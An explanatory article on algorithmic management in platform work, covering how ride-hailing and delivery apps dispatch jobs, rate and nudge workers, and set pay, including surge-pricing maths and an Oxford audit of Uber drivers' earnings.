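# Algorithmic management in platform companies where workers deal with the firm mainly through an app

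## What does it mean to be managed through an app?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, direct, monitor, evaluate, pay and discipline workers, wholly or partly in place of human managers. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and food-delivery companies such as Deliveroo manage workers this way, as do many websites where freelancers sell work to clients they never meet. Their workers rarely deal with a human manager and instead receive offers of work, prices, ratings and suspensions through an app.

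### A driver's shift

*Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) gives the most detailed early account of such a shift. It draws on interviews with 21 drivers for Uber and its rival Lyft in 13 American cities, as well as drivers' forums and the companies' own announcements. The details date from 2014, but the order of events is still a good guide to where the software takes the place of a supervisor.

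Drivers worked without a rota, starting when they switched the app on and stopping when they switched it off. When a passenger asked for a ride, the software chose the driver, as a dispatcher would in a taxi office. It usually chose the nearest one, who then had 15 seconds to accept. The request showed the passenger's name, picture, rating and location. The app had no button for refusing, so drivers who did not want a trip had to let the 15 seconds run out.

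To draw more cars to one part of town, the app shaded that area on the map to show that fares had risen, and drivers decided for themselves whether to go. A supervisor would have sent some of them there. The app also set the fare, and the driver kept 80 per cent of it.

After each trip, the passenger gave the driver up to five stars, which took the place of a manager's appraisal. The software also tracked each driver's acceptance rate, the share of offered trips the driver accepted, and the companies sometimes guaranteed an hourly sum to drivers who stayed above a threshold. Drivers with a low rating and a low acceptance rate risked a review or immediate deactivation, which closed their account and ended their access to the work. Lee and colleagues write that this system let a few managers in each city oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers.

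Food delivery adds another party, the restaurant. Duggan, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic management and app-work in the gig economy*, describe how the Deliveroo app alerts the restaurant and a courier at the same time when a customer orders. They also point out that people still make the policy. The designers, programmers and data scientists who build the app decide how it will recruit, monitor and manage workers. This is roughly the job of a personnel department, although they never meet the workers.

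### The terms

Lee and colleagues coined the term "algorithmic management" in their study of Uber and Lyft. They used it for software that takes on managerial functions, together with the surrounding arrangements that make it work in practice. Duggan and colleagues later reserved the term for self-learning algorithms that make and carry out decisions about workers with little human involvement. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, defines it much more broadly in *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), as any computer-programmed procedure that coordinates labour, with or without artificial intelligence.

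The narrow definition of algorithmic management excludes a fixed rule that blocks every driver below a certain star rating. It also excludes a rota that software drafts and a shop manager corrects. The broad definition covers both, so it is better for comparing platforms with ordinary workplaces.

A digital labour platform is a firm that organises paid work for customers through an app or website, using automated decisions. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), its law on platform work, sets four conditions: the firm provides a service at least partly by electronic means, does so at a customer's request, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor workers or take decisions about them. The directive excludes sites for letting rooms or reselling goods, and sites that only display advertisements from people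 offering their services. The *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026), a treaty adopted in June 2026 by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, has a somewhat looser test. It covers firms that organise "and/or" facilitate work through automated decision-making, which on its face could include companies that claim only to introduce workers and customers to each other.

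Workers are managed through an app when the firm's decisions reach them through it and they have no line manager to turn to. Not all platform workers are managed this way. In a 2022 pilot survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, only 24 per cent of recent platform workers got their tasks exclusively from the platform or app (*Employment statistics*, 2023). Half offered their work on their own initiative, and about six in ten said that neither the platform nor the client set the price. The survey included people who sell goods or let rooms online, which helps to explain these answers. Most research on app-managed work is about a narrower group, drivers and couriers whose jobs and fares both come from the software.

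In a mixed workplace, human managers remain and use, follow or override the output of algorithms. Such workplaces are common, and there are many degrees of automation between a rota program and a ride-hailing app. The Joint Research Centre surveyed the working-age population of every EU country in 2024 and 2025 and found that software automatically allocated the working hours of 24 per cent of workers and the tasks of 21 per cent. Only 2 per cent were subject to strong forms of both digital monitoring and algorithmic management.

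### Work in a place and work online

Location-based platforms supply services at a particular place, such as rides, deliveries, flat cleaning or care for an elderly person. Online platforms supply work that someone can do anywhere with a computer and a connection. *Working without Borders*, a World Bank study (Datta and Chen, 2023), divides online work into freelancing and microwork. Freelancing means larger projects such as software development, graphic design or translation, mostly done by people with intermediate or high skills. Microwork means jobs that clients have split into tasks of a few seconds or minutes, such as labelling what an image shows, and workers earn a small sum for each task.

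Duggan and colleagues think driving and delivery work differs from online freelancing and microwork in more than where it is done. In driving and delivery, an algorithm offers the job to one person. On freelance and microwork sites, the customer generally chooses whom to pay, and on some sites several people can do the same task but only the best result is paid for. On this view, an online freelancer is closer to a trader in a market than to a subordinate.

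Recent European evidence suggests that software can monitor freelancers' work even when clients choose whom to hire. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, and the European Labour Authority surveyed online platform workers in 15 EU countries. According to Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, three-quarters reported constant time tracking and half reported surveillance of their screens. Eurofound classes 43 per cent as subject to comprehensive control, a combination of intensive surveillance, restricted autonomy and game-like incentives.

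### How many people

Two large numbers circulate, 435 million people worldwide and 43 million in the EU. Neither is a count of app-managed workers.

The worldwide figure of 435 million is the top of a range that Datta and Chen estimated for online work alone, leaving out drivers and couriers. Data from websites and web traffic gave 154 million registered workers. A web survey in 17 countries gave 132.5 million people whose main activity is online gig work, and 435 million including those who do it as a second job or only marginally. The range from 154 million to 435 million is 4.4 to 12.5 per cent of the world's labour force. But in welcoming the ILO treaty, Human Rights Watch (2026) cited 435 million as the number of people who earn income through labour platforms generally, in a passage that begins with taxis and food delivery.

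The figure of 43 million platform workers in the EU is a projection. The Council of the EU's *Spotlight on digital platform workers in the EU* gives 28.3 million for 2022 and expects 43 million in 2025, and the European Labour Authority also presents the later figure as an estimate. In December 2026, Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* stated as fact that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

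Even the 28.3 million figure is hard to reconcile with other official data. The EU has a little under 300 million people of working age, so the Council's figure would be about one in ten of them. Eurostat surveyed 16 EU countries and Norway in the same year and found that 3.0 per cent of people aged 15 to 64, including those who let rooms or sold goods online, had done at least an hour of platform work in the previous twelve months. Only about a fifth of this group had done any in the last month, or roughly 0.6 per cent of the working-age population.

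Much of the variation in estimates of platform work comes from differences in survey questions. The ILO's *Realizing decent work in the platform economy* (2024) collects national surveys whose results for similar-sounding measures range from 0.5 per cent of employment in Chile to 4 per cent in the Philippines. Chile's statisticians ask about a person's main job in one week, while Denmark's ask about any platform work in a year. An early Canadian survey covered only passenger transport. Counts based on accounts have a different weakness, since one person may hold several accounts and several people may share one. For people who depend on this work, the most informative European figure is probably from a trade union institute's survey in 14 EU countries, cited by the ILO, which found that 1.1 per cent of workers were "main platform workers", while 4.3 per cent did any platform work.

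Platform firms are easier to count than their workers. The ILO found 193 platforms connecting clients to workers in 2010 and 1,070 in 2023. Of the 2023 total, 357 were online platforms and 334 delivered goods or meals. The figures come from a database in which companies report on themselves, so they may miss some platforms in poorer countries.

### Why employment status matters

An employee works under an employer's direction and has the legal protections that come with employment. A self-employed person sells a service and carries the risks of a business. Most platforms describe themselves as technology intermediaries and class their workers as self-employed. Uber had almost four million drivers and 22,000 employees in about 2019, according to Duggan and colleagues. The Council of the EU estimates that 93 per cent of platform workers in the EU are self-employed.

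Couriers notice the difference between employment and self-employment when something goes wrong. Employees can claim the shortfall if their pay falls below the minimum wage, but a self-employed courier who spends an hour waiting for orders usually cannot. Employees also usually get sick pay. In many countries, an employer must give notice and reasons for a dismissal and may have to defend them before a tribunal, whereas a self-employed worker can, as Simet and Bacciarelli put it, lose an income overnight when the app switches them off. More than half of the recent platform workers in the Eurostat survey had no insurance for unemployment, sickness or accidents at work. About a quarter had cover through another job, and platforms covered between 6 and 8 per cent, depending on the risk.

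Courts in many countries decide a worker's status by looking beyond the wording of the contract to how the work actually runs, especially whether the firm directs and controls it. Algorithmic management is therefore evidence in these disputes. Automatic pricing, ranking and sanctions save a company the cost of supervisors, but they may also persuade a judge that the company is supervising its workers. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that riders for the delivery company Glovo were employees. The Council of the EU estimates that around five million platform workers in the EU are wrongly classified as self-employed.

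Platforms reasonably reply that their workers decide when to work. The drivers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed named flexibility as a main advantage, and 19 of the 21 drove part time. Three-quarters of the workers in the Eurostat survey set their own hours entirely. But workers who choose their hours can still be closely controlled during them, so this reply does not answer the courts' question. Conditions in poorer countries give a better reason not to treat employment status as the whole problem. Datta and Chen note that almost 90 per cent of the labour force in low-income countries works informally, outside labour law and social insurance, so a platform worker there may be no less protected than the neighbours. Some newer rules avoid the dispute about status. The European Union directive, for example, extends its main safeguards on automated decisions to the self-employed.

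### Four kinds of fairness

Workers' complaints about these systems are of different sorts, and research on workplaces commonly separates four.

Distributive fairness is about whether outcomes such as pay and jobs are shared fairly. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, roughly a third of the minimum wage. A complaint about such low pay is a complaint about distributive fairness.

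Procedural fairness means that the firm makes decisions consistently, accurately and without bias, and gives workers a chance to be heard. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo because its system reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they were ill or on strike.

Informational fairness means that people get adequate and truthful explanations. A driver in the study by Lee and colleagues received a request from more than ten minutes away, even though three other drivers appeared to be waiting close to the passenger, and the app did not explain why.

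Interpersonal fairness means treating workers with respect. A courier who reported a crash and received a standard warning about late delivery would have reason to complain of disrespect, regardless of pay.

One event can give a worker several kinds of complaint, but each kind can also occur without the others. The driver with the puzzling request assumed it was a mistake and refused it. Another driver in the same study made longer journeys to collect passengers, sometimes as far as 17 miles, and did not object, because few drivers were out and the assignment made sense: "I just really am the closest." Two remarks from a small set of interviews cannot establish a general effect, but they suggest that some complaints about bad jobs are really about not knowing the reason for them.

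## How does the software hand out work and watch how it is done?

Platforms now deliberately offer drivers some distant requests, because the driver closest to one passenger is sometimes more useful to another. The driver who thought a distant request was a mistake may still have been right. Engineers at several companies, including Lyft, the American food-delivery company DoorDash, and the Chinese firms DiDi (ride-hailing) and Meituan (food delivery), have published papers on how they match workers to requests. These papers leave out the exact formulas and tend to present the systems in a good light, but they give far more detail than the explanations platforms write for the public.

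### What the app records

Dispatch, the automated matching of jobs to workers, starts with the worker's location. While drivers or couriers are logged in, the app sends their position to the platform, which also tracks whether they are free, considering an offer or about to finish a job. DoorDash also estimates how long couriers take to park, collect the food and get back to their vehicles. For parking, it can use the average time at that restaurant over the past month (Weinstein, 2021, *Using ML and Optimization to Solve DoorDash's Dispatch Problem*).

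Platforms use much of the same data to judge workers. They track how quickly workers accept requests, how long they take to complete tasks and how customers rate them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation*. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of research on how employers use algorithms to control work, describes how Uber has also analysed drivers' braking and acceleration to detect erratic driving and suggest a rest.

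### From a request to a match

When an order comes in, the software first rules out most of the workers. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how DiDi's system drops any pairing of driver and order that breaks its limits on pick-up distance or service area, or another business rule. DoorDash still considers couriers who are about to finish a delivery, and looks for other orders that the same courier could collect on the way.

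The software then predicts what would happen if each remaining worker got the offer. DiDi's standard system estimates how likely the driver is to accept, and how likely the passenger and the driver each are to cancel after that. DoorDash estimates when the food will be ready, how long the journey will take and how likely the courier is to accept. Meituan works out the route each courier would probably follow with the new order added, then scores how late the delivery would be and how much farther the courier would travel (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2024, *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms*).

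A formula turns the predictions into a single score for each pairing, and the software looks for the combination of pairings with the highest total. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, give Lyft's version. Let $w_{ij}$ be the score for giving passenger $i$ to driver $j$, and let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the software makes that match and 0 if it does not. The software maximises

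$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,a_{ij}$$

on condition that no passenger and no driver appears in more than one match. Lyft chooses what goes into the score, so this is where the company's priorities enter.

Lyft repeats the calculation every few seconds for all waiting passengers and free drivers in a region. Meituan runs it every 30 seconds for a whole city and needs an answer within ten seconds, before its couriers have moved too far.

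Food orders are harder to match than rides because one courier can carry several at once. DoorDash used to assign one delivery at a time, but its engineers later adopted a method that can plan routes with two or more. In *Potential-Based Greedy Matching for Dynamic Delivery Pooling*, Ma, Ma and Romero (2025) examined eight days of Meituan's data from one city and found that more than 85 per cent of orders shared a trip with another order, rising to 95 per cent at peak times. On average, couriers received the offer about five minutes after the customer had ordered, often before the kitchen had finished cooking. DoorDash sometimes holds an order back because a better-placed courier may soon be free or because the courier would otherwise have to wait at the counter.

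### Why the nearest driver may not get the job

A small example shows how batch matching affects individual drivers. Two drivers are free, and two orders arrive a few seconds apart. The table gives the minutes each driver would need to reach each pick-up.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 2 | 3 |
| Driver B | 4 | 9 |

Under a nearest-first rule, A gets order 1 as soon as it arrives. B is then the only driver left for order 2, and the two spend 2 + 9 = 11 minutes driving to their pick-ups. If the software waits a few seconds and considers both orders together, it gives order 2 to A and order 1 to B, for a total of 3 + 4 = 7 minutes. To put this in terms of Lyft's formula, suppose each match scores 20 points minus one per minute of driving to the pick-up. Nearest-first matching then scores 18 + 11 = 29, and batch matching scores 17 + 16 = 33.

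Driver B saves five minutes, and the second customer waits three minutes instead of nine. But driver A drives a minute longer, and the first customer waits twice as long. A could notice only that a closer job went to someone else. A's app does not show the reason, which is that B was nine minutes from order 2.

Uber's public page *Matching riders with drivers* has an almost identical illustration, in which batching cuts the total from 11 minutes to 8. It says that in its early days Uber matched passengers with the closest available driver, which left some passengers with long waits. The page explains why batching is good on average, but not why a driver did or didn't get a particular job.

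Since 2021 Lyft has considered both distance and what a driver is likely to earn after the trip when it assigns work. Its software continually updates an estimate of the future earnings of a driver at a given place and time, based on the local balance of passengers and cars. A trip's score therefore depends partly on where it ends, and a trip to an airport that is short of cars may score higher than an equally long one in the other direction.

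Predicted refusals can also affect who gets an offer. In *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II*, written with Lyft staff, Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues (2026) simulate a system that multiplies each score by the probability that the driver will accept. In the earlier example, if only order 1 is waiting, A accepts half of such offers and B accepts 90 per cent, then A's expected score is 0.5 × 18 = 9 and B's is 0.9 × 16 = 14.4. B gets the offer despite being twice as far away. Under such a system, a driver who often turns jobs down could receive fewer good ones even though the company has no rule against refusing. Ekbatani and colleagues also test a version that treats every driver as equally likely to accept, which they say a platform might prefer for fairness or simplicity.

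DiDi's newest system will probably make the reasons for a match harder to recover. It replaces the separate stages of prediction, scoring and matching with one model, which engineers train on completed trips and which builds the whole set of matches one pair at a time. An engineer can check how much pick-up time counted in a hand-written scoring formula, but Eurofound's *Platform work* (2025) points out that even the developers of machine-learning systems may struggle to understand a decision. It adds that a simple rule can be just as hard to understand for workers who do not know the rule or the data behind it.

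### Answering an offer

After Lyft's software offers a driver a ride, it cannot offer that driver another until the driver responds or a fixed period, for example ten or twenty seconds, runs out. If the driver refuses, the passenger goes back into a later round of matching. Platforms therefore have a strong interest in acceptance rates. In simulations that Ekbatani and colleagues calibrated to Lyft's data, drivers' basic probability of accepting an offer ranges from 10 to 90 per cent and averages 55 per cent.

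To get round refusals, the software can offer the same ride to several drivers at once, and Lyft has been moving in this direction. In a simulation of 25 minutes of a weekday afternoon in an American metropolitan area, passengers who got a ride waited about 43 seconds for a match when each offer went to one driver. When each offer went to up to three drivers and the first to accept got the ride, the wait fell to about 39 seconds and more passengers found a driver. Waiting for all the answers and picking the best-placed driver produced better matches but took longer, and drivers could accept a job, wait, and then lose it to someone else.

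These results assume that drivers would keep accepting jobs as they did before. That seems doubtful when a job goes to the first driver who accepts it, since drivers would have a reason to accept before thinking about the job.

How much drivers can learn in those few seconds depends on what the platform shows them. Kellogg and colleagues report that Uber long hid the passenger's destination until the driver accepted, which made it hard to judge whether a trip would pay. They also describe "forward dispatch", which Uber and Lyft used to line up a driver's next ride before the current one ended. Drivers could pause it, but it started again once they logged back in and accepted a ride.

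Platforms have a reason to hide information, such as a trip's destination, from drivers. If drivers at the front of an airport queue can see every destination and refuse trips freely, they hold out for expensive ones, and passengers going somewhere cheap wait too long. But if drivers must take whatever trip comes, someone may queue for two hours and get a low fare. UCLA Anderson Review describes this dilemma in an account of research by three academics and an Uber employee. Better software will not remove this conflict of interest between drivers and passengers.

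Since January 2024 Seattle has required many app companies to tell workers about a job before they accept it, and has banned penalties for refusing offers. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance Questions and Answers* (2025), the rules cover workers whom companies class as independent contractors, including couriers. The rules do not cover ride-hailing.

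### Ratings, bonuses and nudges

Platforms that let workers refuse jobs need other ways to influence what they do. One is to track the acceptance rate, the share of offered jobs that a worker takes. Many platforms also track the cancellation rate, the share of accepted jobs that a worker then drops. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), a study of seven American platforms, concludes that workers' acceptance rates, customer ratings and punctuality often affect how many jobs they get and how profitable those jobs are. The organisation's interviews with 95 platform workers between 2021 and 2023 can show that workers experience the system this way, but not how much each measure counts.

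Customer ratings can hurt workers even when customers are satisfied. Human Rights Watch (2025) quotes a worker for the grocery-delivery company Shipt who usually received five stars and said that her pay plummeted immediately after two four-star reviews. Most customers would probably consider four stars out of five praise. Customers' prejudices may also affect their ratings, which the platform then treats as a measure of the worker.

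Tiers and badges combine several such measures into a rank. Their effect on a worker depends on how close the worker is to a threshold. A courier just above one has a strong reason to accept a bad order, because a single refusal could lose them all the tier's benefits, while a courier far below it has little to lose.

Bonuses for completing a set number of jobs also work through a threshold. Suppose a platform promises €60 to anyone who completes 40 deliveries by Sunday night. A courier who has done 38 by Sunday evening will get the full €60 for doing two more, but no bonus for stopping short. The courier therefore has a strong incentive to continue, even though the company hasn't ordered it. Platforms can also time their incentives. *Managing Supply and Demand Balance Through Machine Learning* (Sajin, 2021) explains that DoorDash generally raises pay when demand is high, and that it built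 a system to allocate the extra money in advance.

Nudges are prompts that steer people's choices without requiring anything. Uber has prompted drivers to go home when three passengers in a row reported feeling unsafe. At airports, it invites waiting drivers to set off for the terminal a few minutes before it expects a request. This shortens passengers' wait, but the driver may make the trip for nothing.

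Freelance sites hand out work largely through search ranking, whereas apps for drivers dispatch it. Software picks out the skills in a client's request, compares workers' profiles and past performance, and shows the client only some of the workers. Those left out miss the job without knowing it existed. Upwork has made profiles private after 30 days without work, which hid them from clients, according to Kellogg and colleagues. A break from work can therefore make the next job harder to get. Upwork also scanned chats for words such as "Skype" and "email", and reminded workers of their agreement not to deal with clients outside the platform.

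### Matching and control

Researchers sort these practices in two standard ways. The simpler one separates matching, which brings workers and customers together, from control, which monitors workers and steers their behaviour. Möhlmann and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms* (2021), developed it from a study of how Uber drivers see their work and from interviews with Uber executives and engineers. They found that combining matching and control creates tensions for drivers, who respond partly as traders in a market and partly as members of an organisation.

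The distinction between matching and control matters legally. Eurofound considers matching compatible with self-employment, because intermediaries also do it. Courts in France, Italy and Spain have pointed to platforms' control over the work when ruling that platform workers were employees. Courts in Sweden and Hungary have ruled that workers were not employees in cases where they saw autonomy and no direct hierarchy.

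In practice, matching and control are hard to separate. Giving driver A the farther order is matching, and lowering A's tier for refusing it is control. A dispatch system that predicts A's next refusal from earlier ones does both, because the prediction saves the passenger time and also puts A at a disadvantage for refusing. Both a company that describes such a system as a matching tool and a driver who calls it a penalty could be telling the truth.

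Kellogg and colleagues start from an older theory that employers control workers by directing, evaluating and disciplining them, and find two algorithmic mechanisms for each of the three.

| Part of control | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Restricting | The app hides the destination until the driver accepts |
| Directing | Recommending | A message suggests that the driver go home |
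| Evaluating | Recording | The app logs how long each task takes |
| Evaluating | Rating | Customers award stars |
| Disciplining | Replacing | The platform closes an account and gives the work to others |
| Disciplining | Rewarding | Workers with good scores get better jobs |

Little on this list is new in itself. Assembly lines have long set the pace of work, and personnel departments have tied pay and promotion to written rules for just as long. Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms differ because they can collect more kinds of data, respond instantly, use input from customers and others, and make it hard to see how they reach a result. Their review builds on a tradition that treats work as a struggle between employers and employees, so it is a good guide to the means of control but a weaker one to whether workers also gain from them.

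### How common monitoring is online

The survey of online platform workers by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority, which Eurofound published in February 2026, shows how widespread some of these practices are. It drew almost 4,000 responses but left out drivers and couriers, so it does not measure how often dispatch software controls them.

Among respondents, 78 per cent said that a platform tracked their time, 67 per cent that one monitored their messages and 53 per cent that one tracked their screens. Roughly two-thirds saw leaderboards that ranked them against other workers. More than 40 per cent used platforms that warn workers about substandard work, and between 20 and 27 per cent used platforms that suspend or dismiss people immediately. About a third faced no such sanctions.

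Eurofound sorts the respondents into four regimes. The largest, at 43 per cent, is the comprehensive control described earlier, which also involves sanctions for poor work. Almost a third work under gamified assignment, with moderate monitoring but strong pressure from rankings and little choice of tasks. Another 14 per cent work under freelance surveillance, where they choose their own tasks but are closely watched while doing them. The remaining 14 per cent experience low control and are the closest to traditional freelancers.

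More than half of the software developers were under comprehensive control, and only 10 per cent were under low control. This is surprising, since close digital monitoring might seem to suit simple, repetitive tasks best. Eurofound suggests that platforms may be splitting professional work into smaller pieces that software can supervise. Screen monitoring affected 57 per cent of workers under 35 and 38 per cent of those aged 50 to 65. Eurofound thinks older workers, who have more experience and established reputations, may be choosing less intrusive platforms. That is plausible, but a single survey cannot rule out other explanations.

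### Why firms manage this way

Meituan's history shows why assigning work by software is cheaper than using human dispatchers. At first, experienced dispatchers assigned its orders. The company then automated the job, but its early software matched orders one by one and became too slow as business grew. A team of 30 to 40 people develops the current system, which distributes more than 60 million orders a day among over five million active couriers. Meituan has other staff who deal with couriers and customers, but no firm could hire enough dispatchers to assign that many orders by hand.

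Speed matters because driving to a pick-up takes time that could go to another customer. In a presentation about its business, Uber (2018) divided a driver's hour into idle time, time on the way to a passenger and time on a trip. Suppose that trips last 12 minutes and another passenger is always waiting. If the average drive to the pick-up falls from 5.5 minutes to 3.5, as in the example with drivers A and B, each driver can complete about 3.9 trips an hour, up from 3.4. When cars are scarce, drivers travel farther to each passenger, which leaves fewer of them free and makes the next pick-ups farther still. Azagirre and colleagues call this a "wild goose chase".

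Ratings also let a platform check quality without employing inspectors. This is especially useful to a company that calls its workers self-employed, because a supervisor who gave them orders would undermine that claim. Human Rights Watch argues that American platforms save money by avoiding an employer's taxes and obligations while keeping much of an employer's control. On this account, the software appeals to companies because it helps them avoid legal costs as well as because it is efficient.

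The software still makes the work more efficient. Lyft tested its new matching method for weeks in most of its markets, switching between the old and new versions. It estimated that the new method let drivers serve millions more passengers and raised revenue by over $30 million a year. Liang and colleagues report that since Meituan introduced its current system in 2019, average delivery time has fallen by 20.96 per cent and the distance couriers travel per order by 23.77 per cent. They put the savings at about $230 million a year. Some of Meituan's improvement may have come from growth, though, because the figures compare different periods and the distances between orders tend to shrink as orders increase.

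DiDi's test gives the clearest evidence of what drivers gained. For two weeks the company alternated its old and new systems hour by hour in three cities outside China. Liu and colleagues report that the new system raised the rate of completed trips by 3.86 per cent, shortened pick-up times by 1.84 per cent and increased drivers' income by 2.99 per cent. The total value of trips rose by 2.97 per cent, so drivers seem to have received about the same share of a slightly larger total. Two weeks is too short to tell whether higher earnings would attract more drivers and lengthen the waits between jobs. The average rise in income could also hide losses for some drivers.

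The Lyft and DiDi experiments compare one algorithm with another, so they do not measure what a platform gains over a taxi company with human dispatchers. Comparing ride-hailing with taxis would not be enough to measure that gain, because the two also differ in regulation, fares and the number of cars on the road, any of which could affect how much of the day a driver spends with a passenger.

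## How does the app decide what a worker is paid?

Ride-hailing companies at first set fares like a taxi meter, using a published rate for time and distance, and kept a fixed percentage of each fare. Later they added extra pay at busy times. Uber and Lyft have since moved many of their drivers to dynamic pay, in which software calculates the pay for each job separately.

### A published rate

Under a published rate, the passenger's fare $p$ is

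$$p = b + r_t t + r_d d$$

where $b$ is a base charge, $t$ is the length of the trip in minutes, $d$ is the distance in miles, and $r_t$ and $r_d$ are the rates for each. The driver's pay $w$ is the fare less a fixed commission $c$:

$$w = (1-c)\,p$$

If the base charge is £2.50 and the rates are 15p a minute and £1.25 a mile, a 20-minute, six-mile trip costs £13. After a 25 per cent commission, the driver gets £9.75.

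Uber at first paid its British drivers the passenger's fare minus a commission of 20 per cent, later 25 per cent, according to Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. Drivers could check their pay for any trip with simple arithmetic, and they earned more whenever Uber charged passengers more.

Even with a published rate, drivers could not tell what they would earn in an hour, because they were generally not paid for standby time, when they were logged in without a job. In *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy*, Fisher (2025) treats hourly earnings as the product of the price of an hour's transport, the share the driver keeps, and the share of working time spent with passengers. If an hour's transport costs £40, the driver keeps 75 per cent and passengers are in the car half the time, the driver earns £15 an hour. A platform can lower hourly earnings without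 changing its published rate by letting more drivers log in, so that each spends less of their time with passengers. The extra drivers cost the platform very little, and passengers get their cars sooner.

### Surge pay

When many people want a ride at once, for example after a concert, platforms offer surge pay to attract drivers. They used to multiply the normal rate, but around 2019 Uber began to switch to adding a fixed sum to each trip. Garg and Nazerzadeh (2019), in *Driver Surge Pricing*, give the theory behind the switch, which Nazerzadeh worked on while employed at Uber.

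If a driver normally earns $m$ per minute, pay for a trip of $\tau$ minutes is

$$w(\tau) = s\,m\,\tau \quad \text{(multiplicative surge)}$$

$$w(\tau) = m\,\tau + a \quad \text{(additive surge)}$$

where $s$ is the multiplier and $a$ is the added sum. On the driver's map, multiplicative surge appears as a figure such as "1.6x" and additive surge as an amount in dollars.

Drivers might treat the two differently. In one example, normal pay is 50 cents a minute, and the platform has one short trip and one long trip to fill.

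| | 10-minute trip | 40-minute trip |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pay | $5.00 | $20.00 |
| Surge that doubles pay | $10.00 | $40.00 |
| Surge that adds $12.50 | $17.50 | $32.50 |

Either kind of surge costs the platform $50 for the two trips. Suppose the surge ends within ten minutes, and a driver who takes the short trip then goes straight on to ordinary work. If the surge doubles pay, that driver earns $10 + $15 = $25 in 40 minutes, while a driver on the long trip earns $40, so it makes sense to refuse the short trip and hope for a long one before the surge ends. If the surge adds a fixed amount, the driver who takes the short trip earns $17.50 + $15 = $32.50, the same as the driver on the long trip, and so has no reason to refuse it.

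In ordinary periods the problem is the reverse, since a driver on a long trip may miss the next surge. Garg and Nazerzadeh look for a payment rule under which a driver who wants to earn as much as possible accepts every trip. They prove that multiplying the rate can fail this test when surges come and go, although it passes if conditions never change. The rule that they derive is

$$w(\tau) = m\,\tau + z\,q(\tau)$$

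$$q(\tau) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\left(1-e^{-(\alpha+\beta)\tau}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the market will have changed by the end of the trip, from surge to ordinary or the reverse. The market leaves the state it was in when the trip started at rate $\alpha$ and returns to it at rate $\beta$. The platform chooses one pair of amounts $m$ and $z$ for surges and another for ordinary periods, so that neither short nor long trips are worth refusing.

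If surges last 15 minutes on average and ordinary periods an hour, $q$ for a trip that starts in a surge is about 45 per cent after 10 minutes and 77 per cent after 40. Because $q$ rises quickly and then levels off, the second term is close to a fixed sum for most trips, which makes additive surge a good approximation. When a surge lasts all day, multiplicative surge works better, because a driver who finishes a short trip will find the next one at surge rates too.

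Garg and Nazerzadeh then tested the idea on about 500,000 trips by 3,811 drivers for RideAustin, a non-profit company in Texas that used multiplicative surge. They paired each driver who took a trip with another who seemed to be free nearby, and compared what the two earned over the next 90 minutes. Only long trips became more valuable as the surge rose, and at high surge drivers would often have earned more by refusing a short one. When they recalculated pay with an additive surge that cost the same overall, short trips at high surge became worth about $15 an hour more. This simulation assumes that drivers would have accepted the same trips.

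The switch also moves money between drivers. In the example, the driver on the long trip loses $7.50 and the driver on the short trip gains it. A driver who had learned to wait for long surge trips would earn less, even though the company paid out the same total as before.

### Pay without a fixed share of the fare

Under dynamic pay, the platform sets the fare $p$ and the driver's pay $w$ separately. Its take rate, the share of the customer's payment that it keeps, is then

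$$\text{take rate} = 1 - \frac{w}{p}$$

and it varies from trip to trip. If a passenger pays £20, the take rate is 25 per cent when the driver gets £15 and 50 per cent when the driver gets £10. It is negative if the driver gets £22, because the platform then makes a loss on the trip.

Uber announced its dynamic pay system in London in February 2023, and drivers' accounts suggest that it covered the rest of the United Kingdom by that summer. The system sets pay using the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the probability that the driver or passenger will cancel, and other inputs that Uber does not disclose. Campaigners date the change earlier. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* states that Uber dropped payment by time and distance from 2020 and made its commission variable in 2022.

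The change helped American Uber and Lyft drivers in one way, by showing them a flat sum for the trip and the passenger's destination before they accept, according to More Perfect Union's *Here’s What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers In the Same Room*. But they do not see the fare the passenger pays. British drivers can no longer see it either, and Uber bars them from asking passengers what they paid. One driver told the Oxford researchers that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32.

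### The Oxford audit

Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford have done the most detailed independent study of pay after the change. They used data from data access requests, legal demands by which people obtain the data a firm holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that supports gig workers, made the requests to Uber on the drivers' behalf. Each reply typically contained 40 to 45 files. The researchers removed names and other identifying details, and matched payments to trips by time because the files had no shared number for each trip.

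258 British drivers volunteered data on more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The team worked with Worker Info Exchange and a group of 15 drivers to choose what to measure. One question was how to define working time. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal also counted the time when a driver is logged in and available, and the UK Supreme Court upheld its view in 2021. Between 2020 and 2024, drivers averaged £29.46 an hour on Uber's definition and £15.98 on the tribunal's, before paying for fuel, insurance and the car.

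The next table compares the year before dynamic pricing with the year after, adjusted for inflation. The last row follows from the other two.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, tribunal's definition | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Hourly pay, Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
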